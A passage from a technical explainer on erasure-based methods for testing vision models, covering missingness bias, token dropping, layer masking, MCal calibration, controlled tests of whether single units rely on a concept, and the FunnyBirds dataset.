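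The set-up may have helped the transformer when the most salient patches were erased first. The saliency scores for both models came from a ResNet-50, so the patches erased first were those that mattered most to a ResNet, and the transformer may have relied on others. This can't explain the transformer's advantage when patches were erased at random.

Token dropping also made it possible to tell good explanations from bad ones. When Jain and colleagues erased the patches that LIME ranked highest for ViT-S itself, the labels flipped sooner than with any other ranking. LIME's ranking for a second ViT-S, trained from a different random start, came next. Erasing patches by LIME's ranking for ResNet-50, or in random order, changed few labels. On the original ResNet-50, the four equivalent rankings had given similar results.

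The researchers then trained ViT-S from scratch with half of the tokens missing from each training image. The new model behaved much like the original under erasure, whereas retraining had changed ResNet-50 a great deal. If missing tokens had badly disrupted the original ViT-S, training with them missing should have helped. This is good evidence that the original can handle missing tokens, but the evidence concerns only predicted labels, and two networks can predict the same label while their hidden units respond differently.

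### Removing people from photographs

The MS-COCO experiment is closer to a concept test because it removes a whole category of object. Removing people from 21,634 photographs changed ViT-S's lists of the other objects less than ResNet-50's. Jain and colleagues measured the change by the average Jaccard similarity between the lists before and after removal, and repeated the measurement with different thresholds for counting an object as present.

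A higher similarity isn't always better, since a model that gave the same list for every photograph would score a perfect 1. The erased regions were boxes around the people, so they included some background.

The comparison between ViT-S and ResNet-50 changes both the model's design and how the researchers erased the people. Another experiment by Jain and colleagues, on ImageNet, separates the two effects by blacking out image patches for ViT-S too. Black patches caused much less bias in ViT-S than in ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced it further, so part of the transformer's advantage does not depend on dropping tokens.

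That part could come from the architecture, because attention can give a black token little weight, while a convolution has to process whatever its filter covers. It could also come from training. Jain and colleagues used only random crops and mirroring for both models, so heavier image augmentation can't explain the gap, but the rest of the training recipe differed. Convolutional networks can also learn to ignore flat patches, as one of the two ResNet-50s that Blücher and colleagues tested did. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) also found that a ResNet-50 lost far less accuracy under erasure if its training images had included grey patches.

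### Is a deleted token neutral?

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* treats token dropping as free of missingness bias, and illustrates this with masked photographs that transformers still classify correctly but ResNet-50 does not. Balasubramanian and Feizi also describe token dropping as making a transformer insensitive to both the fill colour and the shape of the mask. Dropping tokens does remove the effect of fill colour, because nothing is filled in, but the mask's shape can still affect the output.

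Deleting a square from the left of a photograph of a plain white wall leaves the same white tokens as deleting one from the right, but with different position codes, so the model's output can differ. Deleting a dog leaves a dog-shaped gap in the position codes, as closely as the patch grid allows. Training only on complete images does not teach a model what such gaps mean. If the training includes object-shaped gaps, the model could learn to recognise the object from them, which is the mask leakage that affects retraining.

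Short sets of tokens might also be unfamiliar in themselves, since ordinary training uses every patch, but the results so far suggest that this does little harm. In *TinyDrop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a small model to find unimportant tokens and dropped them from larger transformers without further training. This reduced computation by up to 80 percent with little loss of accuracy. But erasure tests often remove important tokens, and this result doesn't show how a model behaves without those. Blücher and colleagues' finding that token dropping closely matches diffusion inpainting is more relevant, because they erased regions at random.

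*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) discusses transformers that use redundant patches for internal computation, which may have little to do with what those patches show. The tokens involved have unusually large values. Deleting one may disturb the model more than the loss of a bit of background would. But deletion happens before the first layer, so the model might use a different patch instead. Some developers add registers, which are blank extra tokens reserved for this computation, and these should make token dropping safer.

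Methods that search for damaging deletions need particular care. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) describes a method that explains a polyp detector by discarding the most critical tokens until the prediction changes from polyp to no polyp. Because the search selects for any change in the prediction, it could pick out sets of tokens that the model handles badly as well as tokens that show the polyp. Choosing the region in advance, for example because it contains a dog, reduces this risk.

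The most worrying result comes from chest X-rays, where Sridhar and colleagues modified a vision transformer to accept attention masks. These block attention to the erased patches, which should have the same effect as dropping their tokens. Their KL measure of missingness bias was 0.170 with black patches and still 0.150 with attention masks. This model may handle missing patches poorly, but the measure also counts correct changes in the prediction when evidence is lost, which no erasure method should remove.

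In multimodal models, blocking attention works much better than substituting a neutral-looking token. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tried both the average image token and the model's own padding token. When they removed the whole image, the model's answers diverged from its text-only answers by 1.38 with the average token, 1.45 with the padding token and 0.37 with blocked attention. All three methods did better than black, grey or blurred pixels. Even blocked attention didn't reach zero, perhaps because the prompt still contained the markers that surround an image.

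### Carrying the hole through a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's method for convolutional networks, layer masking, passes a mask through the network together with the image. The mask is 1 where the image is visible and 0 in the hole. At each convolution or pooling layer, the software does the following:

1. Set everything in the hole to zero.
2. Fill a band just inside the hole with averages of the neighbouring visible values, working inward one cell at a time until the band is as wide as the layer's filter.
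3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Mark each output cell as visible if the filter covered at least one visible cell there.

If *g* is the original layer, *x* its input and *m* the mask, the layer now produces a pair:

( *g*(pad(*x*, *m*)), maxpool(*m*) )

Here "pad" stands for the first two steps, and "maxpool" takes the largest mask value under the filter, which gives the rule in step 4.

The band prevents a false edge at the border of the hole. Suppose a filter subtracts each value from the one on its left, and the last visible value before the hole is 6. If the hole contains zeros, the filter outputs 6 at the border, as if the scene had a sharp edge. With the band, the next value is also 6, so the filter outputs 0. When Balasubramanian and Feizi left the band out, a bright edge appeared in the early feature maps of a photograph of a dog.

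Layer masking counts only the visible cells when ResNet-50 averages its final 7-by-7 feature maps. Suppose a channel has the value 8 in the 10 cells that show a dog and 1 in the other 39, so its average is 2.43. If the dog is erased, counting its cells as zeros would lower the average to 0.80, but the average over the visible cells is 1. Deleting tokens has a similar effect in attention, which automatically redistributes their weight among the remaining tokens.

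A ResNet-50 with layer masking labelled more than 70 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly after half of each photograph was removed in 16-pixel patches. A standard ResNet-50 scores about 76 percent on intact photographs. Layer masking did better than filling the removed patches with grey, and grey did better than black. DeiT, a vision transformer, was even more robust than the ResNet with layer masking.

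Layer masking follows individual pixels, so it can trace a dog's outline more closely than token dropping. It also gives a researcher the activations of hidden units. But the output still depends somewhat on the mask, which determines where the smooth band goes and what it contains. Balasubramanian and Feizi report that the shape of the hole has little or no influence on the output with their method. They also argue that training on grey patches isn't enough to stop a network from using that shape as a clue to the class.

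### Discounting unfamiliar images

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep the grey fill and give less weight to erased images that look abnormal. A second network measures how well an image's features match the typical features of each class, and *h* is the best match. The weight, called the inlier score, places *h* on a scale from a fully grey image to the intact photograph:

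*s* = (*h* − *h* for grey) / (*h* for intact − *h* for grey)

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. Qiu and colleagues multiply the class probability for the erased image by this weight. For the sliding grey patch, the drop becomes

drop = *p*(*x*) − *s* · *p*(*x′*)

Suppose the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the weight is 0.5. The ordinary drop is 0.1, and the adjusted drop is 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5. The adjustment makes sense if the model is too confident about strange images, as Qiu and colleagues worried. But if the fill has already lowered the output, the adjustment exaggerates the error. The weight can also fall for the wrong reason, because a natural photograph of an empty lawn matches the typical features of most classes poorly.

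The experimental results are mixed. When Qiu and colleagues added the weights to RISE, the area under the deletion curve shrank by 1 to 3 percent on ImageNet, a slight improvement. On Pascal VOC, a smaller dataset, it worsened from 0.187 to 0.212 for ResNet-50 and from 0.106 to 0.136 for VGG-16. The new method did better on both datasets when they used a deletion score that includes the same weights, but that score isn't independent of the method. Training the second network for ImageNet also took 144 hours on four graphics processors, about seven times as long as Jain and colleagues needed to retrain ResNet-50.

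### An affine map on the class scores

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct the class scores it gives to erased images. Their method, MCal, multiplies the scores by a matrix *W* and adds a list of constants *b*:

corrected scores = *W f*(*x′*) + *b*

Here *f*(*x′*) stands for the scores before softmax, also called logits. To fit *W* and *b*, Sridhar and colleagues collect pairs of intact and erased images and note which class *c* the network predicts for each intact one. They then minimise the cross-entropy:

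loss = average of −ln( probability of *c* under the corrected scores )

The loss is small when the erased image gets the same label as the intact one. Suppose a model labels an intact brain scan "tumor", and after erasure its scores are 1 for "tumor" and 2 for "healthy". Softmax gives "tumor" a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. Adding 2 to the tumor score raises the probability to 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31.

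A task with *m* classes has *m*² + *m* numbers to fit. The brain scans have four classes, so they need only 20. Fitting took no more than five seconds in the runs Sridhar and colleagues timed. ImageNet would need about a million numbers, so for tasks with many classes they suggest restricting *W* to its diagonal, which leaves one factor and one constant per class.

Sridhar and colleagues also prove that the loss is convex in *W* and *b*. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and the corrected scores depend linearly on *W* and *b*. Every local minimum of the loss is therefore a global one, so standard optimisers can't get stuck in a poor solution. The best map isn't unique, because adding the same number to every entry of *b* leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also isn't guaranteed to have the lowest missingness bias, because cross-entropy is only a substitute for the KL measure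 of that bias. They use a substitute because the KL measure depends only on top labels and so has no slope for an optimiser to follow.

The bias varies with the erased area, so a separate map is fitted for each erased fraction of the image, in sixteenths from 0/16 to 15/16, and the nearest one is used. Erasing a dog that covers 40 of 196 patches removes about 20 percent of the image, so the 3/16 map would apply. But the maps were fitted with random patches erased, and one large dog-shaped hole may affect the network differently.

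### How MCal compares with other remedies

Sridhar and colleagues measured missingness bias on chest X-rays with several remedies, all applied to a vision transformer:

| Remedy | Missingness bias (KL) |
|---|---|
| None (black patches) | 0.170 |
| Average colour instead of black | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuning on erased images | 0.027 |
| Attention masks | 0.150 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.165 |
| Vector scaling | 0.202 |
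| MCal | 0.009 |

Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by the same number, while vector scaling multiplies each class's score by its own factor and adds its own constant. Temperature scaling can't change which class scores highest, so it can't change the measure. The difference between 0.170 and 0.165 is therefore probably due to chance, such as which patches the researchers happened to erase.

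On brain scans, fine-tuning rather than MCal did best, reducing the bias to 0.0007. The comparison also favours MCal somewhat, because it uses a specialised map for each erased fraction, while fine-tuning produces one network for all of them. When Sridhar and colleagues fitted one map for all fractions, it usually did worse than fine-tuning.

The MCal paper also reports better explanations from LIME and SHAP on brain scans. The test keeps only the top-ranked patches visible and measures how much confidence the model loses. But MCal's loss rewards outputs that stay the same under erasure, so the model could lose less confidence even if the rankings were no more accurate.

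### When the evidence really has gone

MCal's loss penalises a changed label even when the erasure justifies the change. If black patches cover the entire tumour, for example, "healthy" may be a reasonable answer.

The map can't simply restore the old label, though, because it receives only the scores. In the example of 100 invented brain scans, 50 have tumours, and erasure completely covers 30 of those tumours. If the network then gives those 30 scans the same scores as the 50 healthy ones, the map has to treat all 80 alike, and the loss is lowest when it gives each a tumour probability of 30/80, or 0.375. This is a sensible estimate of what the intact scan showed, but it resembles the conditional average over everything that could be in the erased region, so it has the same drawback.

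Suppose the network gives one of the 30 scans a tumour probability of 0.95 when intact and 0.05 when the tumour is covered. The drop is 0.90 without the correction and 0.575 with it. The corrected figure reflects uncertainty about what lies under the patches, so it understates how strongly the network responds to a visible tumour. If more than half of the scans with these scores contained tumours, the map would label all of them "tumor", including the healthy ones.

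The matrix can also transfer evidence between classes. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top answer to "tennis ball". If many training pairs looked like this, the fitted matrix would convert part of the "tennis ball" score into a "Pomeranian" score. The ball would then partly make up for the missing dog, much as an inpainter might paint a dog at the end of a leash.

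This may have happened with the chest X-rays, where MCal left far less measured bias than attention masks did. Either attention masks leave most of the bias in place, or MCal also removed some of the model's proper response to lost evidence. Radiologists could help settle this by marking which scans still show enough for a diagnosis after regions are erased.

MCal doesn't affect a test of a single unit, because it changes only the final class scores and leaves every hidden unit's activation the same. Correct class frequencies at the output don't show that the hidden layers were undisturbed, although Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artifact of the output. Fitting a similar correction to one unit, so that its activation on erased images matches its activation on intact ones, would tend to remove the drop that the researcher wants to measure. Researchers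 can test a unit directly with token dropping or layer masking, because these methods change what reaches the unit.

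## When does a drop in one unit's activation show reliance on a concept?

To be evidence that a unit relies on dogs, the drop in its activation when a dog is erased must be much larger than the drop when a similar piece of background is erased. Researchers often label units with short phrases such as "detects dogs", and some recent studies check these labels by removing the named thing from photographs. Units are harder to test this way than class scores.

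### How a unit differs from a class score

A class probability lies between 0 and 1, but activations have no fixed scale. A drop of 7 is large for a unit that varies between 0 and 10 across ordinary photographs and small for one that varies between 0 and 500. To compare drops across units, a researcher can divide each drop by the standard deviation of that unit's activation over a large set of photographs.

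Knowing the unit's usual activation on photographs without dogs also helps. Suppose erasing the dog lowers the activation from 10 to 8. If photographs without dogs usually give 1, most of the response remains. If they usually give 7.5, the activation has fallen four-fifths of the way to that level.

Many units set negative sums to zero, so sums of −0.1 and −50 give the same activation, and an activation already at zero can't drop further.

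A convolutional unit also depends on only part of the image, its receptive field, so erasing anything outside this area has no effect on the unit. Each channel contains one unit per position, so a researcher has to choose whether to record the activation at a single position, the average or the maximum. Erasing one of two dogs may not change the maximum, because it may come from the other dog.

Erasure can also raise an activation, either because the unit responds to the fill or because the erased object was suppressing it. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. These neurons are active when there is nothing to erase, so the paper inserts the concept instead. In one test, adding a colourful patch to an image from a "malignant" class produced a much stronger inhibitory response than the unaltered image did.

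### Mapping receptive fields with small patches

In an early unit-level study, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used erasure to measure which part of an image affects each unit. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other, Places-CNN, on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they did the following:

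1. Select the images that activate the unit most from a set of 200,000.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch of random values in a different place.
3. Map how much the activation changes with the patch in each position.
4. Centre the maps on the point where the unit responded most strongly, and average them.

The measured receptive fields were much smaller than the network's design allows, especially in later layers. The table gives each field's side length in pixels for Places-CNN.

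| Layer | Largest possible | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 |

In the last of these layers, the measured field covers only about 14 percent of the area that could affect a unit. A patch of background can therefore lie inside that area and still have almost no effect on the unit.

The method has the same partial control as Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square. Each patch also covers only about 0.2 percent of the image, which limits the disturbance. But a small patch can hide a dog's eye while leaving the rest of its face visible, so the map may miss areas that matter only in combination.

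Zhou and colleagues used crowd workers, not erasure, to name what each unit responds to. The workers saw the 60 image segments that activated a unit most and described what the segments had in common. For about 60 percent of the units in each layer, the workers' label fitted more than 75 percent of the segments. A label describes what the segments share, but a change in activation when the named object is removed is stronger evidence that the unit relies on it.

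Using only the top images also makes a drop harder to interpret, because their activations are unusually high and almost any alteration is more likely to lower them than to raise them. A drop after removing the dog is weaker evidence that the unit relies on dogs if removing a bush from the same image would also have caused one.

### Agents that edit images

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated proposing and testing labels. Their agent, MAIA, uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to write and run small experiments on a unit. It often starts with the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. It then tests candidate labels on new images from Stable Diffusion or on images edited by InstructPix2Pix, which follows written instructions.

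These edits don't need a mask, so the program determines which pixels change. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the program sometimes left the object in place, removed the wrong one, or changed too much of the picture, so they told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, such as a plain shirt in place of a bowtie. As with painting grass in place of snow, a replacement also makes clear what the original object is being compared with when the activation drops.

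MAIA was tested against known answers on 85 artificial neurons built from an object detector. Each neuron's activation is the detector's confidence that a chosen concept is present. Some neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two (trains or instruments), and some to a concept only when another is present (a dog with a leash). Human judges compared pairs of descriptions with the correct answer. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an earlier labelling method, in 73 percent of comparisons, and to a human expert's in 53 percent.

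So MAIA can often find the right label. But an object detector may react to editing artifacts differently from a hidden unit in an ordinary classifier, so the experiment doesn't show how much the edits alone change a real unit's activation. Rott Shaham and colleagues also report that MAIA needs human supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples.

Small samples remain a risk in newer work. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label neurons and learned features. The agent can run many experiments in the 25 rounds it has before it must reach a conclusion. But its instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment, so each comparison may involve only a few images.

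Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check against premature conclusions. They tested models' output scores, but the same check would work for a unit. After the agent names an attribute, a separate language model writes prompts for two new sets of images, one with the attribute and one without. If the two sets' average scores are too close, the agent looks for another explanation, for up to 10 rounds. The agent's results improved with these repeated checks on 130 models deliberately built to rely on particular attributes.

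Both sets come from the same image generator, so its artifacts should affect them about equally, and there is no hole to fill. But the images also differ in lighting, pose and background, so a fair comparison needs many images.

### Removing the concept a neuron is named after

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, also label neurons automatically. They checked some of the labels by using an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the named object from photographs that strongly activated the neuron. The neurons were in the last pooled layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the corresponding neuron's activation to nearly zero, and removing or altering a barometer also lowered its neuron's activation.

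These effects are large, but the test compares only the original photograph with the edited one. Removing a tree from the volcano photograph with the same editor would have shown how much of the drop was specific to the volcano.

Zaigrajew and colleagues report several failures. Some edits left the concept in place, others changed unrelated parts of the scene, and one neuron's activation rose in one photograph out of six. The editor also sometimes returned a picture with a different resolution, which they found could lower activations artificially. Such a drop would seem to confirm any label, right or wrong. They note that it can be hard to tell whether an unexpected result comes from a wrong label or from the editing.

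### Testing sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few learned directions from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one corresponds to a single concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested such features in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using pairs of images meant to differ in just one concept.

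They first matched each concept to a group of up to three features, based on human annotations of real photographs. They then used the image editor Flux2 to make the pairs. After quality checks, they had 2,933 pairs in which a bird's attribute changed, such as a solid belly becoming striped, and 2,534 in which an object disappeared from a scene.

A group counts as 1 if any of its features is active and as 0 otherwise. The score is

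score = (average change when the concept appears) − (average change when it disappears)

Suppose removing umbrellas switches the umbrella group off in 60 of 100 photographs and on in 5. The average change is −0.55. If the test includes only removals, the score is 0.55.

The study has better controls than most. The score dropped to nearly zero for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations. When an edit left a concept alone, the features matched to that concept stayed stable, so Flux2's artifacts were not switching features off indiscriminately.

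For one type of autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, larger sets of features matched the human annotations better, but the score under editing peaked early and then fell sharply. So a feature can be active in the right photographs without responding when the concept changes, which is why a label based on correlation also needs an editing test.

A drawback of the on-off scoring is that it counts a fall from 10 to 0.1 as no change but a fall from 0.1 to 0 as a complete one. Some of the autoencoders also keep only the 32 strongest features for each image, so an edit can switch a feature off by strengthening another feature, even if the first one's value before the cut-off stays the same.

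Klotz and colleagues also measured how often object removal fails, and a classifier proved a poor substitute for human review. People rejected 903 of the 2,504 edited scenes that the classifier had passed (36.1 percent), mostly because part of the object remained. They also reviewed 1,488 scenes that the classifier had flagged as doubtful and rejected 37.3 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the flagged scenes they reviewed included more rare objects. In a blind check of 300 scenes, people rejected 32.7 percent of the unflagged scenes and 41.3 percent of the flagged ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

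### Subtracting a matched control

An invented example shows how much a control can change the result. A unit has an activation of 10 on a photograph of a dog. A researcher erases the dog, then restores it and, as a control, erases a piece of background with the same shape and size.

| Fill | Activation, dog erased | Activation, background erased | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 | 5 | 2 |
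| Inpainting | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

Filling the dog's region with black lowers the activation by 7, and putting the same black shape over the background lowers it by 5. Only 2 of the 7 is therefore specific to the dog's region, so the raw drop makes the reliance look stronger than it is. With inpainting, the drops are 2 and 0.5, which leaves 1.5. The two fills differ much more in their raw drops (7 and 2) than in their corrected ones (2 and 1.5).

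The intact activation cancels out of this calculation:

[*a*(intact) − *a*(dog erased)] − [*a*(intact) − *a*] = *a* − *a*(dog erased)

The corrected drop therefore compares two altered photographs, one with the dog and one without. Both contain the same amount of fill, so the fill should have roughly the same effect on each.

The subtraction removes the fill's share of the drop only if the fill has the same effect over the background patch as over the dog. It doesn't remove the share due to other content, such as the collar or the owner's fingers, which are erased along with the dog. If the background patch hides something the unit uses, such as a leash, the subtraction removes too much.

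### When the subtraction fails

The control has no effect if it lies outside the unit's receptive field. Blacking out a distant corner would leave the activation at 10, so the corrected drop would be 10 − 3 = 7, the same as the raw one. Zhou and colleagues' measurements show that this can easily happen even when the corner is within the largest possible receptive field.

Moving the control closer to the dog helps, but the unit may still be most sensitive where the dog is. A further control blacks out the same shape in the same position in photographs that have no dog but still activate the unit. This shows how the unit responds to the fill at that position, though the fill covers different content.

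Subtraction also assumes that the effects add. Suppose that black anywhere in the receptive field halves the activation, and that removing the dog without leaving a trace would lower it from 10 to 6. Black over the background then gives 5, and black over the dog gives half of 6, which is 3. These values match the table, but the dog's true contribution is 4, twice the corrected drop of 2.

If the fill scales the activation, a ratio is the right correction. With black, the activation is 3/5 of its control value, a 40 percent reduction. With inpainting, it is 8/9.5 of its control value, a reduction of about 16 percent. So the two fills give similar results under subtraction but different results under division. Erasing several background patches of different sizes, in photographs with different intact activations, can help show which correction fits the unit better.

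The cut-off at zero can hide most of an effect. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 10, of which the dog contributes 9, and black lowers the sum by 8 wherever it goes. Black over the background gives 10 − 8 = 2, and black over the dog gives 10 − 9 − 8 = −7, which the unit outputs as 0. The corrected drop is then 2 − 0 = 2, although the dog contributes 9. To fix this, one can record the sum before the cut-off or use a fill that disturbs the unit less.

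### A test for one unit

A test of the claim "this unit relies on dogs" could go as follows:

1. **Fix the measurement first.** Choose the position or average to record, save the value before any cut-off at zero, and measure the unit's usual range. Use different photographs from the ones that suggested the label, so that the test isn't just a repeat of the original observation.
2. **Erase matched control regions.** Use several pieces of background per photograph, with the same size and outline as the dog and a similar amount of detail. They should lie inside the measured receptive field and hide nothing else that might matter. Several regions are better than one because any single patch may contain something the unit uses.
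3. **Use at least two unlike fills.** A flat colour and inpainting make a good pair because they tend to fail in different ways. Black and dark grey would be a poor pair, since they are likely to cause similar errors.
4. **Draw several inpainted samples.** Ten different fills for each dog and each control region show whether a result depends on one lucky or unlucky picture.
5. **Check that the dog is gone.** Use a separate model to screen the pictures, then look at them. Don't use the unit's own activation to decide which pictures to keep, because discarding those with a high activation would guarantee a drop.
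6. **Repeat the test on many photographs.** Include some with moderate activations, and calculate an uncertainty interval for the average corrected drop.
7. **Add the dog as well.** Put a dog into photographs that lack one and see whether the activation rises. As a control, put a different object of similar size in the same place.

For the fifth step, *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check each edited image for the concept. The study uses a model that predicts brain activity from images to find brain regions that respond to particular concepts. Of the 700 edits requested, 10 for each of 70 images, about 400 to 500 are usable. The study also includes images of related things without the target concept. For a dog unit, these could be cats or wolves, since a unit that responds to any furry animal would also pass a test that only removes dogs.

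Testing for reliance on a concept requires many photographs because the effect of removing the concept can vary widely. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) measured how much a concept's importance score changes when an image editor removes the concept. The average change was 0.031 with a spread of 0.065 when real photographs defined the concept, and between 0.013 and 0.016 when generated images did. With a spread about twice the average, a handful of examples can easily show a change in the wrong direction.

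Suppose the corrected drop averages 1.5 over 40 photographs, with a standard deviation of 3. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.5, so the average effect is probably real. With the same average and spread over only 4 photographs, the interval would run from about −3.3 to 6.3. Ten inpainted samples of one photograph share the same dog and background, so they should be averaged and counted as one photograph.

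### Reading results that conflict

The parts of this test can disagree, and the pattern of disagreement often suggests what to check next.

| Result | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected drop is large with black, near zero with inpainting | The inpainter restored the dog or something like it, or black disturbs the dog's region more than the background | The inpainted pictures, and control regions with more detail |
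| Corrected drop is near zero with black, large with inpainting | Black has pushed the unit to zero in both places | The sum before the cut-off |
| Removing the dog lowers the activation, but adding one doesn't raise it | The unit needs a dog together with something else, or the added dog looks wrong | Adding the dog to scenes with a leash |
| Adding a dog raises the activation, but removing one doesn't lower it | Another cue is enough to keep the unit active | Removing both cues together |
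| Removing the dog raises the activation | Dogs suppress the unit, or the fill excites it | The control regions, and adding a dog |

The artificial neurons in the MAIA study illustrate two of these cases. A neuron that responds to a dog only when there is a leash stops activating when the dog is removed, but adding a dog to a scene without a leash has no effect. A neuron that responds to either trains or instruments stays highly active when the train is removed from a picture containing both. Both neurons rely on the concept being tested, even though one of the two tests shows no effect.

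Averaging conflicting results from different fills would hide the disagreement. Suppose filling the region with black gives a corrected drop of 6 and inpainting it gives 0. If the inpainted pictures still contain dog-like shapes, the researcher should discard them and try again. If the dog is clearly gone and the activation is still high, the black fill itself probably caused much of the drop, or the inpainter has added something else that the unit responds to. Where the model allows it, deleting tokens or masking layers gives a third comparison that doesn't use an ordinary fill.

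In the invented example, both fills suggest that the unit relies on the dog to some extent. But its activation is still 8 after inpainting. If the inpainted pictures contain no dog and the unit's activation is usually 1 for pictures without dogs, most of the response comes from something else in the scene, and "detects dogs" is a poor label.

### Birds that can lack a beak

Computer graphics can produce the same picture with one object removed and everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a real photograph. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds* (2023), built a dataset of 50 invented bird species, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To remove the beak, the software renders the scene again without it, so there is no hole to fill.

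A bird without a beak could still be unfamiliar to a network, so the training images include birds with missing parts. If several species match the remaining parts, the training label gives them equal probability. The score for a species should therefore fall when a distinctive part is removed, because the image contains less evidence for that species.

Hesse and colleagues removed one part of the bird at a time and used the drop in the class score as the measure of that part's true importance. They also removed background objects, and counted an object as unimportant if the score fell by less than 5 percent. Removing these objects from the rendered scene serves as a matched control, except that the objects needn't have the same size or shape as the bird's parts.

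They then compared these drops with the importance scores from attribution methods, in 24 combinations of method and network. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts by their true importance. A bad fill can't explain this, since the drops came from images without one. The methods possibly ranked the parts poorly because the measured importance treats each part separately, while a network may use the beak and the eyes together.

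The study measured class scores, but the same images could test the matched-control calculation on a single unit. A researcher could find a channel that responds to beaks, render the bird without its beak, and record the true drop in the channel's activation. Suppose that drop is 4. Filling the beak region with black might give a raw drop of 7 and a corrected drop of 2, while inpainting might give a corrected drop of 3.5. For this channel, inpainting would be closer to the true drop, and subtraction would have overcorrected for the black fill.

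Such a test would show which corrections work on rendered birds, but they might not work as well on photographs. The birds have only five removable parts, each fairly small and with a few fixed designs, whereas a real dog can fill half the picture and varies widely in colour and pose. Hesse and colleagues found that more realistic backgrounds and textures hardly changed their results, but they acknowledge that the dataset doesn't capture every difficulty of natural images. They also trained their networks on birds with missing parts, whereas an ordinary photograph classifier has had no comparable training. They recommend using the dataset alongside tests on real photographs.
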